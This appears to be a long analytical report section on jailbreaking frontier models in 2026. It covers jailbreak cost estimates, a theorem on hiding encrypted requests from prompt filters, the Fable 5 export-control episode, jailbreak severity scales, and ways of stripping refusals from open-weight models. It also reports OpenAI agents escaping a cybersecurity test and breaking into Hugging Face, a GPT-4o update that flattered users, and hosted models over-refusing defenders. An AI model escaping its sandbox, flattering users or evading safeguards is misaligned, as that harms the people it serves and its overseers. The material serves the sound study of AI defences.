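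cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

The estimated cost depends heavily on the method. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, it is $24 in the announcement but $206 for a one-at-a-time attacker, or $954 if that attacker skips the quick screening. The order of the four models stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than as prices. The researchers also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they don't count the attacker's time.

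FAR.AI found no working combinations for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in its random search, so it could not calculate an average cost per jailbreak and used a statistical rule instead. If 0.3% of random combinations worked, a search of 1,000 would still find none about 5% of the time. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.3%. They calculated that finding a jailbreak that rare would cost about $14,200.

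#### What finding none means

That confidence applies only to random combinations of the same 67 techniques. An attacker who uses a different technique, or chooses combinations more cleverly, could spend much less. The expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks about 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert found none for the two stronger models. However, the expert chose all 500 attacks in advance and didn't tailor them to any model.

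FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies because they cost too much to run at this scale, though such attacks tend to be the most effective against well-defended models. The UK AI Security Institute's testers, who could adapt their attacks and had inside information, did find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

The automated graders may also have undercounted successes. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks. A jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests might therefore score only about 73% and fall short of the threshold. But missed jailbreaks probably don't explain the zeros, because the same check found no real jailbreaks among 200 answers from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

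The comparison doesn't separate the effect of classifiers from that of refusal training. FAR.AI credits the two stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced in 2025. The layers around the model probably matter a lot, since without them GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of high-risk biology attempts in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI used different attacks, so its result isn't directly comparable with FAR.AI's, but a model that refuses so few attempts would be unlikely to withstand FAR.AI's test with refusal training alone.

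Newer models may have changed the ranking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. In November 2026, the rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attempt that succeeds on one request may not work on others, so these figures can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks.

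### Weighing refusals against helpfulness

FAR.AI's test used only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that also penalises needless refusals. It combines five sets of tests, one of which checks whether models still refuse when common jailbreak techniques are used. A model's score depends on the share of harmful requests it refuses, which carries more weight, and the share of harmless requests on the same subjects that it answers.

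Suppose a score gives refusing harmful requests twice the weight of answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score (2 × 99 + 70) / 3, or about 89. One that refuses 95% and answers 90% would score about 93, even though it answers five times as many harmful requests. A model that refused everything would score about 67.

Whether the second model is better depends on what harm the requests could cause. Most people would prefer it if the harm is a rude joke, but a company might reasonably accept many more false positives to stop the extra 4% if the harm is a nerve agent. Artificial Analysis avoids some of this difficulty by starting with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and weapons of mass destruction, and leaving out subjects such as bias, where people disagree about the right answer. But a single score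 can't show which kind of mistake a model makes, so a buyer would need to see the two rates separately.

For the index, Artificial Analysis tests hosted models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker would use them that way. An open-weight model could therefore score worse than a hosted one with equally good refusal training.

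### A theoretical limit on filters

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that a filter may need to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for filters that check prompts and run much faster than the model. They showed that, for some models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from harmless ones.

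The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that its creator can do quickly but that takes everyone else a long time. In the best-known kind, the puzzle is to start with a number r and square it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. The answer is

r^(2^t) mod n

For example, suppose r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. Squaring 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can use a shortcut. They compute (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, find that 2^10 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculate 2^4 = 16. The shortcut is still quick when n has hundreds of digits and t is huge. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the factors of n has to do every squaring in order, and extra computers don't help.

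In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the answer to such a puzzle as the key, then hides the encrypted text in the random word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter does not. Blocking unreadable text wouldn't help, because the prompt doesn't look encrypted.

#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only if the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals, and if the model looks for hidden puzzles and solves them. Ball and colleagues built such a model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones, citing a seemingly theoretical flaw that thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million from a project on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. That is a fair warning, but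 the theorem shows only that some possible models can't be protected by such a filter, not that Claude or ChatGPT is one of them.

Further theorems show that even a filter with far more computing power than the model can fail if the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker can use. These results describe a model that is working with the attacker, which is a different problem from an ordinary jailbreak.

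Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check answers, but only where it is hard to tell whether an answer is harmful. Their example is a business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain customers. Instructions for making a weapon are usually easier for a knowledgeable reader to recognise, so this limit matters less for the classifiers Anthropic built.

The proofs also depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions. The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and the others assume either those or standard kinds of encryption. Mathematicians using AI found better attacks on several hard problems in 2026, but no result published by early December of that year rules out time-lock puzzles or the other encryption the proofs need, so the assumptions still appear to hold. Factoring a larger number than before doesn't threaten the theorem, because an attacker can choose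 a larger n. A fast general method of factoring or a large quantum computer would break the repeated-squaring puzzle, but the theorem could then rely on newer puzzles based on learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers expect to be hard for quantum computers too.

Anthropic's 2026 system isn't a filter in the theorem's sense, because its probe reads the chat model's activations. If the model has decoded a disguised request, the probe can use the result without repeating the computation. This is consistent with Ball and colleagues' conclusion that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. A probe isn't guaranteed to recognise every harmful request either, but it doesn't need as much computing power as the model to have a chance of recognising them.

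#### Whether raising the cost is enough

A filter can be useful without catching everything if it makes dangerous help hard enough to get. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project with many steps. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting full details for each step. If the project has ten steps, the chance of getting full details for all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

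Real attackers would do better than this if they could retry failed steps or fill the gaps from a textbook, and worse if they couldn't tell which answers were wrong. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a jailbreak that works on one step is more likely to work on the next. Still, a filter that often fails to block single questions can be much better at stopping a long project.

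A higher cost deters some attackers more than others. A search costing $14,000 would put off most people who are curious or angry, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. FAR.AI points out that someone who can't jailbreak one model can try another, so in July 2026 an attacker who wanted help with explosives or hacking had little reason to spend $14,000 jailbreaking Claude when Grok was much cheaper to jailbreak. Biology was better protected, because random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, and switching between them would not have made that search easier.

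## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Claude Fable 5 had strong classifiers, but the US government still restricted it over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, and customers had no access to it for more than half of June 2026. It was the most capable Claude model Anthropic had offered to the public, and it blocked more harmless work than any earlier one, so it is a useful test of Altman's idea that better products give people less reason to jailbreak.

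### Three days on the market

*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first thought the model too dangerous to release. On 9 June, the company released Fable 5 to everyone but limited the less restricted Mythos 5 to organisations that already had access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview. Those organisations included members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (MacRumors, 2026) names Apple as one of them.

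Reviewers were impressed by the model's abilities. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, found it better than almost every other public model "by a considerable margin" (Fortune, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that it completed 16.1% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real remote work. That was about twice the score of the next-best model. But users complained from the start that it refused too many requests.

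On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Simon Willison, a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute to see when it would stop answering. The first failure came at 9:59 pm (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

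### Why the government acted

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", which turned out to be Amazon. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

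According to CNAS, officials had heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, and the Commerce Department stepped in when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. It was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic believed officials had seen only one potential jailbreak, so the accounts differ on how much evidence the government had.

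The government had some reason to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards, so a serious failure of those safeguards could give an attacker the same abilities. An official who heard about a jailbreak three days after launch could not have known how much of that ability it made available.

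CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, says that the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and extended the method to longer tasks within days. Anthropic nevertheless maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if the institute's method worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal.

An export control was an odd remedy because it sorted users by nationality, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order as written, a British hospital would have lost access to Fable 5 while an American criminal could have kept using it. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the reported bypass concerned safeguards on Fable 5.

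### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic gave the same task to other models and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could also reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. The company concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and had only allowed routine defensive work.

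This is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the technique could give them, because a method that finds easy vulnerabilities in one program might find harder ones in another. Anthropic says the technique did not find harder ones, but the company was judging its own product while that product was off the market.

Anthropic's description of the finding also changed. On 12 June Anthropic mentioned only a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that the model had written exploit code in one case. Anthropic's later list of restricted uses includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. The code may have been harmless, since every other model could write it, but the safeguards had still failed to block something Anthropic meant them to block.

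Willison called the order "nuts". Anthropic objected most strongly to the precedent the order set. It argued that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models for them would halt almost all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are less willing to let developers decide how serious a jailbreak is. They write that AI companies listen to researchers who report jailbreaks, but dispute the severity of the findings, set their own timetable for fixes and don't promise to act. They are describing the industry in general, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many of these companies. If they are right, a government that had waited for Anthropic to judge the jailbreak's severity would have been relying on the company with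 the most to lose from the answer.

CNAS did not take a side on how severe the jailbreak was. It proposed that two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, run a permanent process to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. In this case, such a test could have shown before the order whether weaker models gave the same answers. Anthropic had checked this by the evening of 12 June, so the test need not have taken long.

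### The safety margin

The dispute turned partly on what Anthropic calls the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 1 and 100 of 100,000 requests about software are harmful. The company must choose the score above which it blocks a request.

| Block requests scoring above | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
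|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 of 100 | 1,000 of 99,900 |
| 0.2 | 99 of 100 | 8,000 of 99,900 |

The stricter setting blocks four more harmful requests and 7,000 more harmless ones, or 1,750 harmless requests for each extra harmful one. That may be worth it to prevent an attack on a power grid.

The margin also protects against disguised requests. If a jailbreak halves a request's score, a harmful request that scored 0.9 falls to 0.45, which would get past the looser setting but not the stricter one. A probably harmless request that scored 0.3 falls to 0.15 and gets past both. Anthropic calls this second case a minor jailbreak, and it classified Amazon's finding and every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

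A wider margin therefore makes minor jailbreaks more common. When a company blocks more harmless requests, users have more ways to get a blocked answer that can't hurt anyone, and the press can report each one as a jailbreak. So the number of reported jailbreaks could rise after a change that made the model safer.

In early July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block.

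| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking in, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
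| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow, apart from errors |

Security professionals do much of the work listed in the second row every day, when companies hire them to break into networks and report the weaknesses. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't check who they are or whether they have permission, so Fable 5 refuses them along with criminals.

### The return, and the price of the fix

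On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone. This order makes sense if the main concern was who could use the models, because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards but also few users. The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, a single new classifier ended the 18-day standoff, and CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government withdrew the controls. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government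 had restricted a model whose original safeguards its own experts rated highly.

The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would stop a different one. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so it is impossible to judge whether the tradeoff was a good one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that users found the model too restrictive even before the change.

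The fix also fits poorly with Anthropic's own policy. The company wants Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, so that defenders can repair them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique did only that, yet the new classifier blocks it. Fable 5 then passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The change gave the government something specific to approve and may have prevented more serious uses of the technique, but it probably had little effect on the behaviour described in the report.

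*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce". Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly said in a letter that the company also agreed to work with the government on future releases.

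OpenAI soon faced similar limits. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to delay a wider launch. The Center for AI Safety reports that this request was also about cybersecurity. OpenAI said this kind of arrangement should not become the long-term default. Its customers had to wait for a better model even though nobody had reported a jailbreak like Amazon's in GPT-5.6.

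### Loosening the biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Someone who asked what a blood test meant could get an answer from an older model instead. The company knew this would frustrate people, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

Harmless and dangerous work are unusually hard to separate in biology. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic also judged that Fable 5 could give someone trying to build a biological weapon abilities they could not find elsewhere, a much more serious finding than anything in Amazon's report.

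On 7 August Anthropic replaced the classifier with a retrained version. Before retraining it, the company had added detailed exceptions for harmless uses to the classifier's constitution and asked experts to comment. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to an older model fell by about 85% with the new classifier.

Most of the benefit went to patients, students and medical staff. Fable 5 still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says it is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company gave no figure for how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses, saying only that it would still "generally" respond to harmful and dual-use research. The 85% therefore measures the gain in convenience but not any loss of safety.

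Anthropic is relying on identity checks for professionals. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved users access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with looser rules on biology. The program takes the same approach as restricting Mythos 5 to chosen partners, but applies it to a larger group.

### Stronger models and frustrated users

Altman expected a company to learn over time how to give people what they wanted within broad limits. Anthropic set stricter limits for Fable 5 because the model could do more damage if misused, and it blocked more requests that were close to dangerous ones. That gives more people a harmless reason to look for a way around the rules, which is the opposite of what Altman predicted.

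Besides having some requests blocked, customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to help it study and stop jailbreaks. A law firm or hospital with strict privacy rules might find that harder to accept than an occasional refusal. One critic quoted by Fortune objected more broadly that concentrating such abilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity".

The fallback to an older model reduces the motive to jailbreak. A user who would have been refused gets an answer instead, and for most debugging the older model is probably good enough. The fallback helps least with difficult security or biology work, where the user chose Fable 5 because other models could not do the job. Those users may also have the skill to find a jailbreak. Some can get approved access, but a freelance security tester is less likely than Apple to qualify as a trusted partner.

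The August change is more encouraging for Altman. Anthropic taught the classifier to make finer distinctions, which gave many people what they had wanted without making the model less capable. A patient asking about test results no longer has much reason to disguise the question. But the improvement came from better safeguards rather than a better model.

Nobody has published figures on whether any of this changed the number of jailbreak attempts. Anthropic could find out, because it tightened the same product's rules on coding on 1 July and loosened its rules on biology five weeks later. If blocking harmless requests drives people to jailbreak, attempts involving coding should have risen in July and those involving biology should have fallen in August. Anthropic would have to allow for the publicity, which may have led more people to test the model after its return.

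### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious Amazon's finding was. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that by 3 July Anthropic had published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

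| What the scale scores | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Attackers would struggle to obtain the technique | It is already public |

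Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak reveals one very dangerous flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak. A zero for capability gain, unlike a zero for the other scores, ends the assessment and sets the level to 0, however broad, easy or public the jailbreak is.

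Capability gain also depends on the quality of the answers. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible vulnerabilities and only two are real, the score is lower because an attacker needs expertise to tell which two. A high jailbreak tax would therefore make a jailbreak less severe on this scale.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because attackers would have learned of a way into a vast number of systems. If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer, the capability gain is zero and the level falls to 0, because the flaw is well known and every security scanner detects it.

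By this reasoning, Amazon's finding would probably score 0 or close to it, if Anthropic was right about the weaker models. Anthropic wrote the scale after arguing this same point with the government, so it isn't neutral here. The principle is still sensible, because a government that wants to prevent attacks should care most about what a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do.

However, measuring a jailbreak against other tools could lower severity scores even as the total danger grows. If every company's models get better at hacking and their safeguards don't keep up, each new jailbreak will score as less severe because attackers can already get similar help elsewhere. The scores also depend on whether a rival's easily jailbroken model counts as an existing tool. If it does, one careless company could lower the severity scores of jailbreaks found in everyone else's models.

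CNAS had proposed its own four measures a few days earlier. Three overlap with Anthropic's: universality, the danger of what a jailbreak unlocks, and how widely people can obtain it. The fourth is depth, or whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft doesn't score depth separately, though it matters a good deal for hacking. CNAS also proposed that government agencies do the scoring.

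Security teams already score ordinary software flaws on a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that people who score jailbreaks can learn from two decades of experience with CVSS and related systems. Jailbreaks will probably be harder to score than software flaws, because a jailbreak may work on some attempts and fail on others.

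In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in the style of CVSS. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These correspond to the first three scores in Anthropic's draft. Ferreira does not list discoverability, though the Forum may treat it as part of ease of deployment. The clearest change is that an industry body now backs the proposal. This should make it easier for a government to compare jailbreaks of different companies' models, although the companies are still writing the standard for judging their own products.

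### The November pause

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently stopped general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. This delayed some launches. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

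CyberScoop also reports a six-week delay to Anthropic's latest model to give researchers time to develop new protections. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can use AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them. On that view, a company whose safeguards have fallen behind its models should wait. Waiting also puts the company at a disadvantage, because competitors can keep releasing models.

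In June Anthropic had faced a similar choice over Fable 5's biology classifier and released the model with a very wide safety margin so that people could use the rest of it sooner. By November it apparently no longer thought a wide margin was enough for its newest models, and it withheld them from the general public.

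## Open-weight models, whose refusals users can remove

Anthropic kept its models' weights on its own computers, so it could hold back its newest models in November 2026 and change the classifiers on Fable 5 while people were using it. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because downloaded copies keep working whatever the developer later decides.

### What changes when the weights are public

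*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company went back to the old one. OpenAI couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. It could have published a corrected version, but nobody would have had to install it.

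Anyone running the model can also leave out any classifier the developer published with it. They can remove the refusals trained into the weights almost as easily, either by suppressing the small part of the model's internal activity that refusals depend on or by training the model further until it stops refusing. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of altered models, cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

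Refusals can also weaken by accident. Many companies adapt an open-weight model to their work by training it further on their own documents. Casper and colleagues warn that this can make the model more willing to give harmful answers, even when the documents are harmless.

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute broke open-weight models in about the same time as closed models with weaker defences, and much faster than well-defended closed models. FAR.AI's summary of the talk by Davies gives the latter difference as about 15 times. Davies gives no number in the talk itself, but says there has been "much, much less progress" when attackers can change the weights.

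The ratio depends heavily on which closed model is used for comparison. If it is the one that took the institute about five hours to break, the open-weight model took about 20 minutes. Some other companies' hosted models took only about 30 minutes, so the ratio for those would be just 1.5. But attack times don't measure how long a successful attack remains useful. A company can block a jailbreak of its hosted model, which forces the attacker to start again, whereas once one person removes an open-weight model's refusals, everyone else can download the result.

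### How widely people use altered models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* counted altered models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, by searching for terms such as "uncensored". By September 2025 there were 8,608 listings with 43.1 million downloads. These listings were less than half a per cent of the models on the site, and one popular unaltered model alone had 38.4 million downloads. Downloads also overstate the number of users, because one person may download the same model for each new machine. The search terms included "roleplay", so the count may include some models whose refusals had not been altered.

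The study also tested 20 of the altered models on 50 unsafe requests. On average, they complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered models. Smaller altered models sometimes complied as often as far larger ones.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 unrestricted models by tracing which existing models and training data people had used to build new ones. Their definition is broader because it covers any model without safeguards, including base models that were never trained to refuse. The most downloaded model they mention, with more than 19 million downloads, is a base model. Many people download base models to build ordinary products, so those downloads are poor evidence of demand for forbidden answers. Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings related to unrestricted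 models. Most of the interest there was in erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a later count by the security research company 10a Labs, distinguishes people who remove refusals from those who compress the altered models to run on ordinary computers and repost them. Between January 2024 and March 2026, the company found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original. Three accounts had posted 52% of the copies. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies remain under other accounts and on other sites, so a takedown rarely removes the model.

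In November 2025 a free tool automated most of the work of removing refusals, and new altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. But the number of applications using such models had begun to rise several months earlier, when another service made them easy to install. Easy installation seems to have mattered more to users than a wider choice of models.

10a Labs found 1,643 of these applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as hacking or fraud. The other 75% could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. This resembles the mix of motives among people who jailbroke ChatGPT in 2023, but it doesn't show what share of use is harmful, because criminals have good reason not to publish their code.

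Hugging Face bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but it is hard to say whether a model without refusals was designed for that. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site hosted more than 6,500 altered models in July 2026. In early October it took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking, but left up others with similar descriptions. The model it took down was a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that removing them only turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research on refusal directions made such tools possible, felt "a bit torn".

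### The case for publishing weights

Much of what outsiders know about how refusal works comes from open-weight models. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by reading and changing a model's activations, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't let the public do with their hosted models. Casper and colleagues write that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available. Publishing weights also lets more companies compete and takes some control over AI away from a few large developers.

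People who run their own model don't need a jailbreak to get harmless content that hosted products refuse. A novelist can use it to write a violent scene, and an adult can use it to write erotica, without proving their identity or letting a company keep the conversation.

Security teams have a more urgent reason to want open-weight models. They lose time when a hosted model refuses legitimate work, such as analysing malware or explaining how an exploit works. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Talos, Cisco's threat research group, is named after this lost time.

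Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff asked their usual hosted model to help investigate, and it refused. They switched to GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, but the change delayed their response. Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so most other companies would have found the switch much harder.

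According to Bianco, the penalty used to be worth accepting because hosted models were so much better at reasoning and writing code. By August 2026, open-weight models had closed most of that gap, while the guardrails on the best hosted models had tightened. Bianco advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse, and to have a fallback ready or use a model that won't refuse them.

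The Hugging Face case is persuasive, but it is one incident, and Bianco doesn't give refusal rates from other companies. Developers can also reduce the penalty by verifying defenders in advance, as Anthropic does for some of its partners. That doesn't help a company that learns during an attack that it needs approval. An open-weight model on the company's own machines would still work, and many investigations wouldn't require the best model available.

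### The case against

Attackers have the same advantages. Bianco points out that they "don't even need to jailbreak anything", because they can choose a model with few restrictions. When AI companies banned state-sponsored hackers from their services, the hackers moved their research to models they ran themselves, where no company could close their accounts or read their requests.

Harm from altered models has been clearest with images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For text models, the danger depends more on what the model can do. In September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, which wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

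Bianco's argument that refusals hurt defenders more than attackers holds only because attackers have a good alternative. If the best open-weight models were years behind hosted ones, an attacker refused by Claude would lose as much as a defender would. As open-weight models improve, refusals by hosted models therefore harm defenders less but also become less useful.

Open-weight models can also help people attack closed ones. An attacker can search for jailbreaks on a private copy, with unlimited attempts and no monitoring, then try the successful ones on a hosted product. Individual attack strings may not transfer well. In experiments by Meade and colleagues, suffixes found on one open-weight model rarely worked on models trained with preference optimisation. General techniques probably transfer better, since FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with combinations of techniques it had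 collected mostly from public sources.

An unrestricted model can be useful even if it is too weak to do the whole task. Franco used one to write the attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and the two Fable models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* describes a demonstration in which researchers got an unrestricted model to write basic malware, then gave a more capable model with safeguards only the second half of the task, which was to improve the malware into ransomware.

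### Training meant to survive alteration

The most direct defence is to train a model so that its safeguards survive later changes. Some methods simulate an attacker during training by repeatedly retraining a copy of the model to misbehave, then adjusting the original to make such retraining less effective.

Researchers usually measure resistance in training steps, each one an adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best resisted for only several hundred steps. Defences that lasted longer tended to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent.

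One likely reason is that developers train against a narrow set of attacks. An attacker can use different training data, change the size of each adjustment, or alter the model in some other way. Casper and colleagues suggest training against more varied attacks, but they doubt that any safeguard could survive enough retraining. The practical aim is to make retraining expensive, but even thousands of steps may cost an attacker only tens of dollars.

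### Leaving dangerous material out

An attacker cannot uncover dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data.

Their filter had two stages. Software first searched each document for terms on a list of biological vocabulary. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small language model then selected which of the rest to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

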